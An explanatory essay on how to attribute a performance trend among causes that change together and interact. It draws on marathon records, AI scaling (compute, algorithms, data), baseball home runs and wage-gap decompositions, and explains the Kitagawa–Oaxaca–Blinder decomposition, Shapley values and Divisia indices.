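# Attributing a performance trend to several causes that change together and interact

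## One trend, several causes

Attributing a trend means dividing a change in measured performance among its causes. Economists do this for the growth of national output, sports scientists do it for records, and researchers have recently tried it for the rising scores of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The task is simple when only one cause changes, but in most long trends several causes change over the same years, and the effect of one often depends on how much the others have changed.

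Marathon running is a familiar case. On 26 April 2026 the Kenyan runner Sabastian Sawe won the London Marathon in 1:59:30, the first marathon under two hours in a race eligible for records. World Athletics confirmed the record in July, and its *Ratified* (2026) says Sawe beat the previous record, set in 2023, by 65 seconds. In the 1950s winning times were around 2 hours 20 minutes, according to Scientific American's *The science behind the Adidas shoes* (2026).

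Much about the race changed between those dates. *Evolution of world running record performances for men and women* dates better carbohydrate loading, and an intake of 30 to 60 grams of carbohydrate an hour during the race, to the 2000s, and racing shoes with a carbon-fibre plate to 2017. According to CNA's *How two men smashed through an 'unbreakable' marathon barrier* (2026), Sawe's team reported an intake of about 115 grams an hour and training weeks of up to 240 km, and he wore a shoe that weighs less than 100 grams. The physiologist Michael Joyner and colleagues, whose list appears in *Advanced footwear technology in well-trained athletes*, add drafting (running in the shelter of others), pacing and new ways of doping. A discussion of the race on the Boston radio station WBUR, *The 'how' behind the sub-two hour marathon* (2026), opened with "Was it the shoes? The nutrition? The training?"

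The AI case is similar. An AI model is a program that gets its abilities from training, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts a very large set of numbers until the model does well on example material. *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI, shows that the best score on an index combining many tests has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models appeared. These models work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without that ability have gained 6 points a year.

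Four things that affect those scores have changed. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a developer uses to train a model. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown fivefold a year for the leading language models since 2020, which means it has doubled every 5.2 months and grown about 10,000-fold in all. Algorithms are the design of the model and the procedure for training it. The standard example of an algorithmic change is the move from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer. Data is the material a model is trained on, and developers have moved from raw web pages towards filtered text and text generated by other models. Elicitation means getting better performance from a trained model through prompts, tools, fine-tuning or more computing time per answer.

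Opinions differ even within Epoch AI on how much each cause contributes. The dashboard's commentary treats scale as the main cause. A post in the organization's newsletter, which carries only its writers' own views, offers the guess that better algorithms and data increase the value of compute by a larger factor each year than developers increase the amount of compute.

### Factors, counterfactuals and scales

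A factor is one of the causes on a list that the analyst has to draw up. The newsletter post counts the arrival of reasoning models as progress in software. Another analyst could classify the models' longer thinking as elicitation, and would then credit its effect to elicitation instead of software.

A counterfactual is what performance would have been if one factor had changed and the others had not, such as how Sawe would have run in shoes from 2015 with the same training, food and rivals. If the shoes affect pacing, the analyst also has to decide whether to hold pacing fixed or let it change with the shoes. *Pacing Profiles in Half-Marathon and Marathon Running* reports that the new shoes may be associated with faster starts and sharper slowing late in the race among women, though not among men.

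Interaction is the part of a joint effect that differs from the sum of the effects each factor has alone. How large it is, and whether it exists at all, depends on the scale. On a level scale the analyst measures change as a difference, on a log scale as a ratio. Marathon physiology shows why this matters, since the usual model, as *Physiological Resilience* presents it, is a product:

marathon speed = maximal oxygen uptake × fraction of it the runner can sustain × 60 / running economy

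Running economy is the oxygen a runner needs to cover a kilometre, so a lower figure is better, and the 60 converts minutes to hours. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a runner averages 19 km/h and finishes in 2:13:15. Better fuelling alone would raise the sustainable fraction enough to add 5 per cent to the speed, or 0.95 km/h, and better shoes alone would add 6 per cent, or 1.14 km/h. The formula multiplies these effects, so with both changes the runner averages 21.147 km/h and finishes in 1:59:43. Adding the two separate gains would give only 21.09 km/h and a finish in 2:00:03. The difference of 0.057 km/h is an interaction on the level scale. There is no interaction on the log scale, because the joint ratio of 1.113 is exactly 1.05 × 1.06, and logarithms turn that product into a sum.

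Taking logs removes the interaction only if each factor's percentage effect stays the same regardless of the other factor. There is reason to doubt this for a marathon. Grivas (2026), in *A physiological perspective on the first official sub 2 hour*, interprets fuelling, shoes, pacing and other factors as "interacting supports" for a single ability, keeping up speed when tired. Sawe ran the second half in 59:01 after a first half of 60:29. If carbohydrate keeps a runner's stride efficient after 30 km, and the shoes help most when the stride is still efficient, then the shoes' percentage effect depends on fuelling. This is an interpretation, since Grivas works from split times and race reports, and nobody measured any of these effects separately in Sawe.

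### A common unit for AI progress

AI researchers compare the benefits of better algorithms and bigger computers by measuring both in training compute. When a new method reaches a given level of capability with less training compute than an old one, the compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which the old method's training compute would have to rise to match it. If the old method needs four times as much, the gain is 4. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this gain. Algorithmic progress here means better performance from the same training compute.

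Since effective compute is a product, the choice of scale matters far more here than it did for the runner. Training compute has been growing fivefold a year. If methods also become twice as efficient in a year (again an invented figure), effective compute rises tenfold. On the log scale, compute gets 70 per cent of the growth and methods get 30 per cent, with no interaction left over. On the level scale, effective compute rises from 1 to 10, a gain of 9 units. Compute alone would have added 4 units and better methods alone 1, so the interaction accounts for the other 4, close to half the total. The interaction's share grows with the size of the changes, which is why it was under 3 per cent for the marathon runner.

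The log scale gives that 70–30 split only if the new method saves the same proportion of compute at every model size. The Epoch AI newsletter post first makes this assumption by drawing the two curves as parallel lines, then drops it. Some improvements are scale-dependent, meaning that their compute-equivalent gain changes with the amount of training compute. Such an improvement has no single gain to enter in the sum, and taking logs does not remove its interaction with compute.

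Elicitation fits the unit less well. Longer thinking uses compute when someone runs the model, which isn't included in the count of training compute. When elicitation involves further training, developers have published little about how much compute that training used.

Outsiders can often estimate a model's training compute, but they can't directly measure the quality of its algorithms. Many studies therefore estimate how much improvement the extra compute explains and label the rest algorithmic progress. The rest is a residual, the part of a change that remains after the analyst has credited the measured factors. A sports scientist uses the same method when he subtracts the time saved by shoes and drinks from a runner's total improvement and attributes the remainder to training.

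A residual includes the effects of whatever the analyst omitted or mismeasured. In AI studies this usually includes better data, which is why the Epoch AI post uses the term "software progress". It can also include compute. DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT, kept 97 per cent of BERT's capabilities with 3 per cent of its training compute. The usual count gives a compute-equivalent gain of about 30, but it leaves out the compute used to train BERT. A study that counts this way will attribute some of the effect of BERT's compute to better software.

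### Three meanings of "how much was due to X?"

Someone who asks how much of the fall in marathon times was due to the shoes may want any of three numbers. The first is how much time the shoes alone would have saved runners at the start of the trend, say in 2010, with their training, food and pacing unchanged. The second is how much time the runners of 2026 would lose if they gave up the shoes and kept everything else. The third is the shoes' share of the total improvement, when that total is divided among all the causes so that the shares add up to it.

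These numbers suit different purposes. World Athletics already limits the heel of a racing shoe to 40 mm, and if it considered a full ban, it would need to know the loss on removal. A historian asking whether an earlier invention would have brought the two-hour marathon forward needs the effect at the start. The share is useful for dividing credit among the causes.

The distinction doesn't matter if the causes don't interact. Suppose the shoes save a runner the same number of seconds whatever the runner eats and however the race unfolds. Then giving the shoes to the runners of 2010 would speed them up by exactly as much as taking them away would slow the runners of 2026. If the other factors behave in the same way, their separate savings add up to the whole improvement, and there is no reason to credit the shoes with more or less than the seconds they save.

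Now suppose the shoes do more for a well-fuelled runner. The runners of 2010 gain less from them than the runners of 2026 would lose. With shoes and fuelling as the only two factors, the two effects at the start add up to less than the improvement, because neither includes the part that needs both. The two losses at the end add up to more than the improvement, because taking away either factor destroys the joint part and the sum counts it twice. To state a share, somebody has to decide who gets the joint part. The signs reverse when two factors do the same job. If a pacemaker and a disciplined group of rivals each suffice to stop a runner from starting too fast, then each looks valuable alone and neither looks valuable on removal. (With three or more factors, interactions of opposite sign can cancel, and two of the answers may then agree by accident.)

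The gap can be much wider in AI. The Epoch AI post suggests that reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time on GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, but probably became very important at the scale of GPT-4, from 2023. The post cites no experiment for this judgement. If it is right, adding reasoning training alone at the start would have had almost no effect, while removing it at the end would have a large one. Someone could truthfully report either figure as the contribution of reasoning training.

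### Two separate difficulties

Suppose the London race could be rerun any number of times with the same athletes, and that four factors (shoes, food, pacing and training) each had an old and a new version. Sixteen races would cover every combination. They would show how the new shoes change the result when the other three factors are old, and how removing them changes it when the other three are new. But if the factors interact, working out the shoes' share of the improvement also requires a rule for dividing the joint effect, which more races would not provide.

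History gives us only one path from the old combination to the new, rather than all sixteen races, and shoes, drinks and training plans all improved along it. Statisticians call factors collinear when they move so closely together that the data cannot be used to tell their effects apart. Even specially arranged attempts seldom separate the factors. In Vienna in 2019, Eliud Kipchoge covered the distance in 1:59:40 behind a pace car and rotating teams of pacemakers, in an event that did not count for records, but his helpers also handed him drinks throughout, so pacing and feeding changed together. In AI, training compute and methods have both improved year after year. As the Epoch AI post points out, we cannot tell from the released models how GPT-4 would have turned out with ten times the compute and the techniques of its day, and someone would have to train that model to find out.

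People often confuse the two difficulties. Daniel Lieberman, a Harvard biologist, told Scientific American that there is "no question" that the shoes make people faster, but also that their share of the credit is impossible to determine because training and nutrition improved as well. Both remarks can be true, since a cause can have a real effect even if its share is unknown. *The impact of advanced footwear technology on running performance and pacing* cites an analysis of elite results from 2012 to 2021 that points to about 1 per cent more speed with the new shoes. Better evidence could in principle separate the shoes' effect from the other improvements Lieberman mentions, but even perfect evidence would not answer Grivas's objection to treating the supports as separate explanations.

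Causes that change together and causes that interact pose separate problems, and either can occur alone. If two factors do not interact but have always risen together, each has a definite share of the trend, but nobody can determine it from the historical record. If an experimenter has tested every combination and found a strong interaction, the effects are all known, but assigning shares still requires a rule. Long trends tend to have both problems, and the interaction is then the hardest part to estimate, because an analyst needs cases where each factor changed without the other, and these are rare when everything improved together.

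## Two causes and the interaction between them

An invented example shows interaction more clearly than a real one because it can leave out other causes. Suppose that in a baseball league only hard fly balls (hard hits that travel high) become home runs. In an early season, 20 per cent of batted balls are hard fly balls, and 10 per cent of those become home runs. Ten years later, the figures are 40 per cent and 15 per cent. The share of batted balls that become home runs has therefore risen from 0.20 × 0.10 = 2 per cent to 0.40 × 0.15 = 6 per cent.

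The share of batted balls that are hard fly balls (composition) changed, and so did the chance that a hard fly ball is a home run (the conversion rate). If only composition had changed, the home-run rate would have been 0.40 × 0.10 = 4 per cent, a gain of 2 points. If only the conversion rate had changed, it would have been 0.20 × 0.15 = 3 per cent, a gain of 1 point. These gains add up to 3 points, but the actual rise was 4, and the remaining point is the interaction.

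Out of every 1,000 batted balls, the early season had 200 hard fly balls and 20 home runs, and the later season had 400 and 60. Of the 40 additional home runs, 20 come from the 200 extra hard fly balls at the old conversion rate, and 10 come from the better conversion rate on the original 200. The last 10 come from the better conversion rate on the extra 200. They needed both changes, because with the old hitting those balls would not have been hard fly balls, and at the old conversion rate they would have stayed in the park.

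An analyst who wants two shares that add up to 100 per cent has to assign those 10 home runs to the two factors. The usual way is to change one factor at a time. If composition changes first, the home-run rate goes from 2 to 4 per cent, then to 6 when the conversion rate changes, so composition gets 50 per cent of the rise. If the conversion rate changes first, the home-run rate goes from 2 to 3 per cent, then to 6 when composition changes, so composition gets 75 per cent. Both calculations use the same data and neither contains a mistake. They differ because each credits the interaction to the factor that changes last.

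As with the marathon shoes, composition has two figures, an effect of 2 points at the start and a loss of 3 points if it is removed at the end.

### The Kitagawa–Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition

Social scientists have long used this arithmetic to compare groups of people. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) traces it to three papers with different aims. In 1955 Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist and demographer, wanted to explain differences between two populations' rates, such as their death rates. An older population has a higher death rate even if people of any given age die at the same rate in both places, so she separated the effect of composition from the effect of the age-specific rates. The other two papers came in 1973 from economists who did not cite Kitagawa. Ronald Oaxaca wanted to estimate how much discrimination women faced in the American labour market, and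 Alan Blinder studied the wage gaps between white and Black workers and between men and women.

Oaxaca and Blinder used regression to estimate, for each group, how average wages depend on characteristics such as schooling and experience. Each coefficient is the amount by which wages rise with a characteristic, such as an extra year of school. A gap in average wages between the groups can then come from different characteristics or from different coefficients.

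Let Y be the average outcome, X the average characteristics and b the coefficients, with a subscript 0 for the first group or period and 1 for the second. (With several characteristics, each product below is a sum over all of them, and the regression's constant counts as the coefficient of a characteristic that always equals 1.) The threefold version keeps the interaction separate:

Y₁ − Y₀ = (X₁ − X₀)b₀ + X₀(b₁ − b₀) + (X₁ − X₀)(b₁ − b₀)

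The terms on the right are the composition effect, the coefficient effect and the interaction. In the baseball example they are 2, 1 and 1 points. Popli (2022), in *Decompositions*, credits this version to Jones and Kelly (1984), though Kitagawa had already given a three-part split for rates.

The twofold versions have no interaction term because they merge it with one of the other two. An analyst who values the change in composition at the old coefficients leaves the interaction in the coefficient effect:

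Y₁ − Y₀ = (X₁ − X₀)b₀ + X₁(b₁ − b₀)

That gives 2 points and 2 points. Valuing it at the new coefficients moves the interaction into the composition effect and gives 3 and 1:

Y₁ − Y₀ = (X₁ − X₀)b₁ + X₀(b₁ − b₀)

*The Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition in Stata* (Jann, 2024) presents this last form as the simplest. Kitagawa's two-part formula multiplies the change in each factor by the average of the other factor's old and new values. It attributes 2.5 points to composition and 1.5 to the conversion rate, so each gets half of the interaction. With two factors, this is also the Shapley result, which averages each factor's contribution over the two orders in which the factors can change.

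Kitagawa never thought of her method as regression, but Oaxaca and Sierminska (2023) prove that it agrees with the economists' regression method under certain conditions. The outcome has to be a yes-or-no variable, and the characteristics have to be categories that do not overlap. In an ordinary least-squares regression on such data, the coefficient for each category is the rate within that category, and the average of each category's indicator is the category's share of the group. The regression formula then turns into Kitagawa's formula term by term. The baseball example meets these conditions, since a ball either is or isn't a home run and either is or isn't a hard fly ball. The economists' method also handles outcomes that are not yes-or-no, such as wages, so Kitagawa's method is a special case of it. Oaxaca and Sierminska think the combined name can mislead for that reason, but its use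 has spread. They found 358 references to it in December 2022 and 717 in September 2024.

All these formulas deal with a difference between two averages, not with what makes individual cases differ. The US Census Bureau's 1993 manual *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* illustrates this with poverty. Race may strongly predict whether a person is poor, yet a change in the population's racial make-up may contribute almost nothing to the change in the poverty rate between two years. Similarly, hard fly balls could be the only source of home runs in every season and still add nothing to the trend through composition, if their share had stayed at 20 per cent.

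### Choosing the reference group

Economists value the difference in characteristics using one group's coefficients, and call that group the reference group. As Popli points out, someone who takes men as the reference assumes that, without discrimination, employers would pay everybody on the men's terms. David Neumark argued in 1988 that this means assuming pure discrimination against women, whereas taking women as the reference means assuming pure favouritism towards men. A labour market could contain both. When the two groups are two periods, the choice is between the old coefficients and the new ones.

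How much the choice of reference group matters varies a good deal. Flachaire and Picard (2025), in *Decomposing Inequalities using Machine Learning and Overcoming Common Support Issues*, study the wages of 712 Hispanic workers in the Chicago area. The average log wage of native-born workers was 0.1434 higher than that of foreign-born workers, a gap of about 15 per cent. A linear regression that accounts for age, sex and education leaves 0.0664 (46 per cent) of the gap unexplained if the foreign-born are the reference group, and 0.1222 (85 per cent) if the native-born are.

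The two versions differ by the interaction term, so the interaction here is about −0.056, close to two-fifths of the gap in size. Because it is negative, the separate effects add up to more than the gap. Popli remarks that this term is often small in applied work, and it is small in Flachaire and Picard's other data set. Among 29,217 American employees in 2012, the gap in average log wages between men and women was 0.2608, and the unexplained part was 0.2884 with women as the reference and 0.2707 with men. Both figures exceed the gap because measured characteristics alone would predict slightly higher wages for the women. The Chicago estimates are much less certain, with standard errors of about 0.045, but they are a reason to calculate the interaction before assuming that it can be ignored.

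### Why "unexplained" does not mean "caused by"

Analysts usually label the composition effect "explained" and the coefficient effect "unexplained". The unexplained part may not be discrimination, and in the baseball case, a livelier ball may not be the reason for the better conversion rate.

Suppose someone then measures how hard each ball left the bat and finds two kinds of hard fly ball. Home runs make up 25 per cent of the very hard ones and 5 per cent of the ordinary ones, and neither figure has changed in ten years. In the early season a quarter of the hard fly balls were very hard, which produces the average of 10 per cent. In the later season half of them were, which produces 15 per cent. With three categories of batted ball instead of two, composition accounts for all 4 points of the rise, so the conversion effect and the interaction both disappear. The ball itself was the same throughout.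 Researchers studying the real rise in home runs had to use measurements to separate such explanations.

Unmeasured differences of this kind are one reason Popli describes these decompositions as accounting. Another is that the method changes coefficients while holding people's characteristics fixed, though those characteristics may change in response. In Popli's example, if employers paid union members on non-union terms, the members' characteristics would probably change too. Similarly, a livelier ball in baseball could make hard fly balls more rewarding, so hitters would try to hit more of them. Part of the change in composition would then be an effect of the ball, but the formula would still count it under composition.

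Flachaire and Picard note that if women have less access to education, the "explained" part of the wage gap can also hide earlier discrimination. People may also disagree about which characteristics to include. Oaxaca, in *The challenge of measuring labor market discrimination against women*, names agreement on the relevant qualifications as the first problem in interpreting a remaining wage gap as discrimination. Opacic, in *Disparity Analysis*, proposes separating the task of describing a gap from the task of predicting how an intervention would change it. The Kitagawa–Oaxaca–Blinder method belongs to the descriptive task.

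The choice of outcome can change how much of a difference is explained, even for the same people and characteristics. In Jann's data on German workers aged 25 to 55, average log wages were 0.134 higher in the public sector than in the private sector, and schooling and full-time experience accounted for 94 per cent of that difference. Jann also decomposed the difference in the Gini coefficient of wages, a measure of inequality, which was 0.057 higher in the private sector. Here the difference in schooling and experience worked slightly in the opposite direction, so the unexplained part, at 0.066, was larger than the whole difference.

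Splitting the unexplained part by characteristic requires another arbitrary choice, because a regression with a constant has to leave out one category as the baseline. If the baseline in the baseball regression is "all other batted balls", the 1-point coefficient effect (measured at the old composition) is attributed entirely to hard fly balls, which is sensible. If the baseline is "hard fly balls", the constant rises by 5 points and the other batted balls are assigned an effect of −4 points, although their home-run rate was zero throughout. The total is 1 point in both cases. Popli reports that economists have suggested ways to standardise the baseline but have not agreed on one.

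### What flexible models change

The standard formulas assume that the outcome is a straight-line function of the characteristics. If the true relationship is curved and the two groups lie on different parts of the curve, their regressions will show different coefficients even though the same curve describes both. Machine-learning models can fit curves and combinations of characteristics that the analyst hasn't specified.

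Flachaire and Picard use double machine learning. One model predicts wages from characteristics, and another predicts the probability that a person with those characteristics belongs to a given group. They combine the two so that small errors in either have little effect on the result. To avoid overfitting, they fit the models on half the sample, calculate the decomposition on the other half, and repeat this for 100 random splits.

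With the flexible models, the unexplained gap for the Chicago workers is 0.119 with the foreign-born as the reference and 0.134 with the native-born, much closer together than the 0.066 and 0.122 from the straight-line models. Some of the apparent interaction may therefore have come from assuming that the relationships were straight lines. But the standard errors are about 0.07, half the entire wage gap, so the agreement could be luck. For the gap between men and women, the flexible models change almost nothing. Flachaire and Picard suggest that this is partly because most of the characteristics in that data set are categories, so few of the relationships could be curved.

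Flexible models have trouble when one group contains people with no counterpart in the other. Flachaire and Picard cite a study of 1.7 million Swiss employees by Strittmatter and Wunsch, who found that 55 per cent of women in the private sector had no comparable man on the ten characteristics that mattered most for men's wages. A linear regression extrapolates its line to cover such people, but a flexible model has no fixed line to extrapolate, and analysts often drop the unmatched people, which changes the population they describe. Long trends have the same problem whenever the later period contains something the earlier one lacked.

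For each combination of characteristics, Flachaire and Picard use as the reference the average of the two groups' wages, weighted by the number of people from each group who have that combination. No one then needs a counterpart in the other group, and the Chicago estimate becomes 0.108, with a smaller standard error. But this reference can attribute part of the gap to a characteristic that has no effect on pay, which they illustrate with long hair. Suppose men earn 20 an hour and women earn 16, regardless of hair length. The groups are equally large, and 10 per cent of the men and 90 per cent of the women have long hair. The reference wage is then 16.4 for long-haired people and 19.6 for the rest, so it averages 19.28 for men and 16.72 for women. Hair length appears to explain 2.56 of the gap of 4, or 64 per cent. With either men's or women's wages as the reference, it would correctly explain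 none of the gap.

Flexible models can reduce errors in estimating a counterfactual, but the analyst must still choose which counterfactual to use, and Flachaire and Picard themselves call the choice of reference "arbitrary". A nonlinear method is not automatically safer either. In *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations*, Quintero, Stephenson and colleagues (2025) warn that common decomposition methods can attribute a difference to the wrong cause. In their example, a jobs programme helps the people of one city more than those of another, and the reason could be the participants or the local labour markets.

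### Interaction depends on the scale

The baseball example has so far used percentage points, which are a level scale. In ratios, the share of hard fly balls doubled, the conversion rate rose by a factor of 1.5, and the home-run rate tripled. Since 2 × 1.5 = 3, the natural logarithms add up exactly (0.69 + 0.41 = 1.10) and the interaction is zero. Composition accounts for 63 per cent of the log rise, whichever factor is changed first.

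Oaxaca used the same method for wages. In a later chapter, he writes the ratio of men's to women's earnings as a discrimination factor multiplied by the ratio of their productivity, then takes logs.

Taking logs removes the interaction only if the factors multiply. Suppose that 1 per cent of all other batted balls are also home runs, in both seasons. The overall rate then goes from 2.8 to 6.6 per cent, a ratio of 2.36. Composition alone would have raised it by a factor of 1.64 and conversion alone by 1.36, which multiply to only 2.23. An interaction remains in logs, but it is only about 6 per cent of the rise, compared with 26 per cent on the level scale. The Chicago wage gap was measured in logs and still had a large interaction, because a regression for log wages adds up products, each of them a characteristic times its coefficient.

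Taking logs can also create an interaction that is absent on the original scale. If two hitters each go from 10 home runs to 20, their total goes from 20 to 40, and each adds 10 regardless of the other. Either hitter's increase alone would multiply the total by 1.5. With no interaction on the log scale, both together would multiply it by 2.25, but they multiply it by 2, so the interaction on that scale is negative.

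The right scale depends on the question. A league that wants to know where its 40 additional home runs came from is asking about levels, and 10 of those home runs needed both changes even if the effects are additive in logs. Someone comparing growth rates has good reason to use logs.

The choice hardly matters for small changes, but it determines the answer for large ones. If performance is the product of two factors that grow a-fold and b-fold, the interaction's share of the rise in levels is (a − 1)(b − 1) / (ab − 1). The first and third rows of the table are the earlier examples of the marathon and of training compute and methods.

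| Growth of A | Growth of B | Interaction, share of rise in levels | A's share if A changes first | A's share if A changes last | A's share in logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 1.06 | 2.7% | 44% | 47% | 46% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 75% | 63% |
| 5 | 2 | 44% | 44% | 89% | 70% |
| 10 | 10 | 82% | 9% | 91% | 50% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 98.9% | 0.1% | 99.0% | 40% |

In the last row, performance rises from 1 to 100,000. Factor A alone would have added 99 units and factor B alone 999, and the other 98,901 needed both. An analyst working in levels could attribute a thousandth of the rise to A or nearly all of it, depending on whether they count A first or second. Growth on this scale does occur, as the training compute of leading language models has already grown by more than either factor in that row.

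## Ways of dividing the interaction, and the case against dividing it

An analyst who doesn't want the result to depend on which factor changes first can average each factor's contribution over every possible order. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed this rule in 1953, in game theory, for dividing money that a team has earned when some of its members work better together. *Decomposition procedures for distributional analysis* (Shorrocks, 2013; first version 1999) applied the rule to economics, with factors in place of team members.

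In the baseball example, the rule gives 2.5 points to composition and 1.5 to the conversion rate. Kitagawa's formula gives the same figures in one step, because averaging 0.20 × 0.10 and 0.20 × 0.15 is the same as multiplying 0.20 by 0.125, the average of the two conversion rates.

The shortcut works only for two factors. Suppose performance is the product of three factors and each doubles from 1 to 2, so that performance rises from 1 to 8. Multiplying each factor's change by the averages of the other two gives each factor 1 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 units, which accounts for only 6.75 units of the 7-unit increase. The Shapley shares are 7/3 each and add up to the full 7.

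### The formula and its axioms

With n factors there are n! possible orders, but many of them put the same factors ahead of the one in question. The general formula, which Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, set out for economists, takes those orders together. The share of factor j is

Cⱼ = Σ [k! (n − k − 1)! / n!] × [f(S and j) − f(S)]

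The sum runs over every set S of the other factors, including the empty set, and k is the number of factors in S. f(S) is the performance when the factors in S have their new values and the rest have their old ones, so the second bracket is what factor j adds once the factors in S have changed. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the factors in which exactly those in S come before j. With three factors, that fraction is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 for each S with one factor, and 1/3 when S contains both other factors.

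*The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) works through a game with three players. Alone they earn 7, 11 and 14. Players 1 and 2 earn 18 together, players 1 and 3 earn 21, players 2 and 3 earn 23, and the whole team earns 25. Player 1 adds 7 in four of the six orders in which the players can join, and 2 in the two orders where it joins last. Its Shapley value is the average over all six orders, 5.33. Players 2 and 3 get 8.33 and 11.33.

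The same numbers can be calculated from the interactions. Players 2 and 3 earn 2 less together than separately, and the full team falls short by a further 5. The Shapley rule subtracts 1 each from players 2 and 3 for the pair's loss, and 5/3 from every player for the full team's further loss. It always divides an interaction equally among the factors involved, regardless of how much each one changed.

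Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies all four of these axioms. The shares must add up to the total. A factor that never makes a difference must get nothing. Two factors that always add the same amount must get the same share. If an analyst decomposes two outcomes separately, such as the home runs of two leagues, each factor's two shares must add up to its share of the combined outcome. All four sound reasonable, but they single out one answer only after the analyst has chosen the list of factors, the scale, and the start and end states.

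### How the list of factors changes the shares

In the earlier example of three multiplied factors that each double, each factor gets 33.3 per cent of the rise in levels because the three are interchangeable. Merging two of them into a single factor that quadruples raises the third factor's share to 35.7 per cent, although nothing about that factor or its effects has changed. The third factor adds 1 unit if it changes first and 4 if it changes last, so it gets the average, 2.5 of the 7 units. Its share rises because one unit of the rise required all three doublings, and it now gets half of that unit instead of a third.

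Suppose three factors each grow tenfold and an analyst merges two of them. In levels, the third factor's share rises from 33.3 to 45.5 per cent, and this discrepancy grows with the trend. On the log scale, its share stays at exactly one third, because there is no interaction to divide. An analyst of AI progress faces this choice when deciding whether to treat algorithms and data as two factors or as one called software, and on a level scale the share attributed to training compute would depend on that decision.

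Guillermo Owen extended Shapley's rule to groups in 1977. His version keeps the members of a group next to each other in every order, so their shares add up to what the group would get as a single factor. In the doubling example, the two grouped factors get 32.1 per cent each. The detailed and merged tables now agree, but the third factor still gets 35.7 per cent, and the analyst still has to justify the group. Audoly and colleagues recommend judicious grouping to save computing time, since the number of combinations doubles with every added factor. Grouping can save a good deal of time, but in levels it also changes the shares.

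### Credit along the path that history took

Another way to avoid choosing an order is to use the order in which the changes happened. Suppose that the share of hard fly balls and the conversion rate both rose in ten equal yearly steps. For each year, the analyst values the change in each factor at the other factor's level at the start of that year. The interaction within a year is 0.02 × 0.005, or 0.01 points, so over the decade the interactions add up to 0.1 points instead of 1. With a hundred steps, they would add up to 0.01 points. *Additive Decompositions with Interaction Effects* (Biewen, 2012) points out that interactions vanish when the changes become infinitesimal.

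In that limit, credit for each factor accumulates continuously. If c is the share of hard fly balls and r the conversion rate, composition's share is ∫ r dc and the conversion rate's is ∫ c dr. When both rise steadily, composition accounts for 2.5 points and the conversion rate for 1.5, the same as the Shapley shares. The split would be 2 and 2 if the hitters had changed their swings in the first five years and the conversion rate had risen only in the last five, and 3 and 1 if the conversion rate had risen first.

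Because of this dependence on the path, a factor can be assigned a nonzero contribution even when everything ends where it started. Suppose composition rises, then the conversion rate rises, then composition falls back to its old level, and finally the conversion rate does too. Both factors and the home-run rate are back where they began. But the rise in composition added 2 points at the low conversion rate, and its fall subtracted 3 at the high one, so the accounts show −1 point for composition and +1 for the conversion rate.

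Economists use the continuous method in Divisia indices, which the French economist François Divisia devised in the 1920s. A Divisia index of output grows at the weighted average of its products' growth rates (g), where each weight (w) is the product's current share of total value:

growth of the index = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ

Adding up this growth over time gives the log of the index. Nobody observes prices and quantities continuously, so statistical offices approximate the Divisia index with chained indices, whose weights they update at short intervals. Oulton (2022), in *The Divisia approach to measuring output and productivity*, defends the Divisia index as the standard that practical indices should aim to meet, but also says that its final level can depend on every price and quantity along the way.

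Hulten (2009), in *Growth Accounting*, restates the conditions he found in 1973 for avoiding this. The weights must come from the slopes of a single underlying function, and that function must be homothetic or linearly homogeneous, depending on the application. For production, linear homogeneity means constant returns to scale, so doubling every input doubles the output.

Those conditions make the total independent of the path, but the split between factors is independent of the path only under a stricter condition, that each factor's effect, on the chosen scale, does not depend on the other factors. Similarly, a walker who ends up 300 metres higher has gained 300 metres by any route, but how much of that she gained while going north depends on the route, unless the northward slope is the same however far east she has gone. The simple baseball example meets the stricter condition in logs.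 It no longer does when 1 per cent of the other batted balls are also home runs, and composition then gets 58 per cent of the log rise if it changes first and 64 per cent if it changes last.

The continuous method has a clear advantage over the Shapley rule because merging some factors doesn't change the share given to the others. If three factors double together at the same steady rate, the third gets one third of the rise in levels, and it still gets one third after the analyst merges the other two. Oulton proves a similar property for Divisia indices. A statistician gets the same result by combining all industries at once or by first building indices for manufacturing and services and then combining those.

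A drawback is that the division depends on when each cause changed. If two leagues have the same early and late seasons, composition can get 50 per cent of the credit for the rise in one and 75 per cent in the other, solely because of what happened in between. That may suit a historian, because the extra home runs in the intervening seasons did arise in a different sequence, but it is a poor measure of how powerful each change was.

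### Dividing a trend and dividing R-squared

Researchers also apply the Shapley rule to R-squared, the fraction of the variation between cases that a regression accounts for. In the method Audoly and colleagues describe, the outcome f(S) is the R-squared of a regression that includes only the variables in S. The starting point, a regression with no variables, has an R-squared of zero, so the shares add up to the R-squared of the full regression.

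Such a table can give completely different results from a decomposition of a trend, though the two look much alike. Suppose the average speed of marathon runners follows the quality of their shoes exactly, year by year. Entry fees have no effect on speed, but they have risen over the same years and have a correlation of 0.99 with shoe quality. A regression of speed on shoe quality alone has an R-squared of 1, on fees alone 0.98, and on both 1. The Shapley share of shoe quality is (1 + 0.02) / 2 = 0.51, and that of fees is (0.98 + 0) / 2 = 0.49.

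If the analyst instead uses the full regression to divide the change in speed between the first year and the last, the fees have a coefficient of zero and get no share of the change in either order. The axiom about factors that make no difference doesn't rule out credit for the fees in the R-squared table, because the fees raise R-squared when the shoes are missing from the regression. The table measures how much each variable helps to predict speed, and two variables that rise together can predict it almost equally well even if only one of them affects it.

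The opposite error is to attribute a trend to a variable that explains differences between cases but hasn't changed over time, such as a constant share of hard-hit fly balls.

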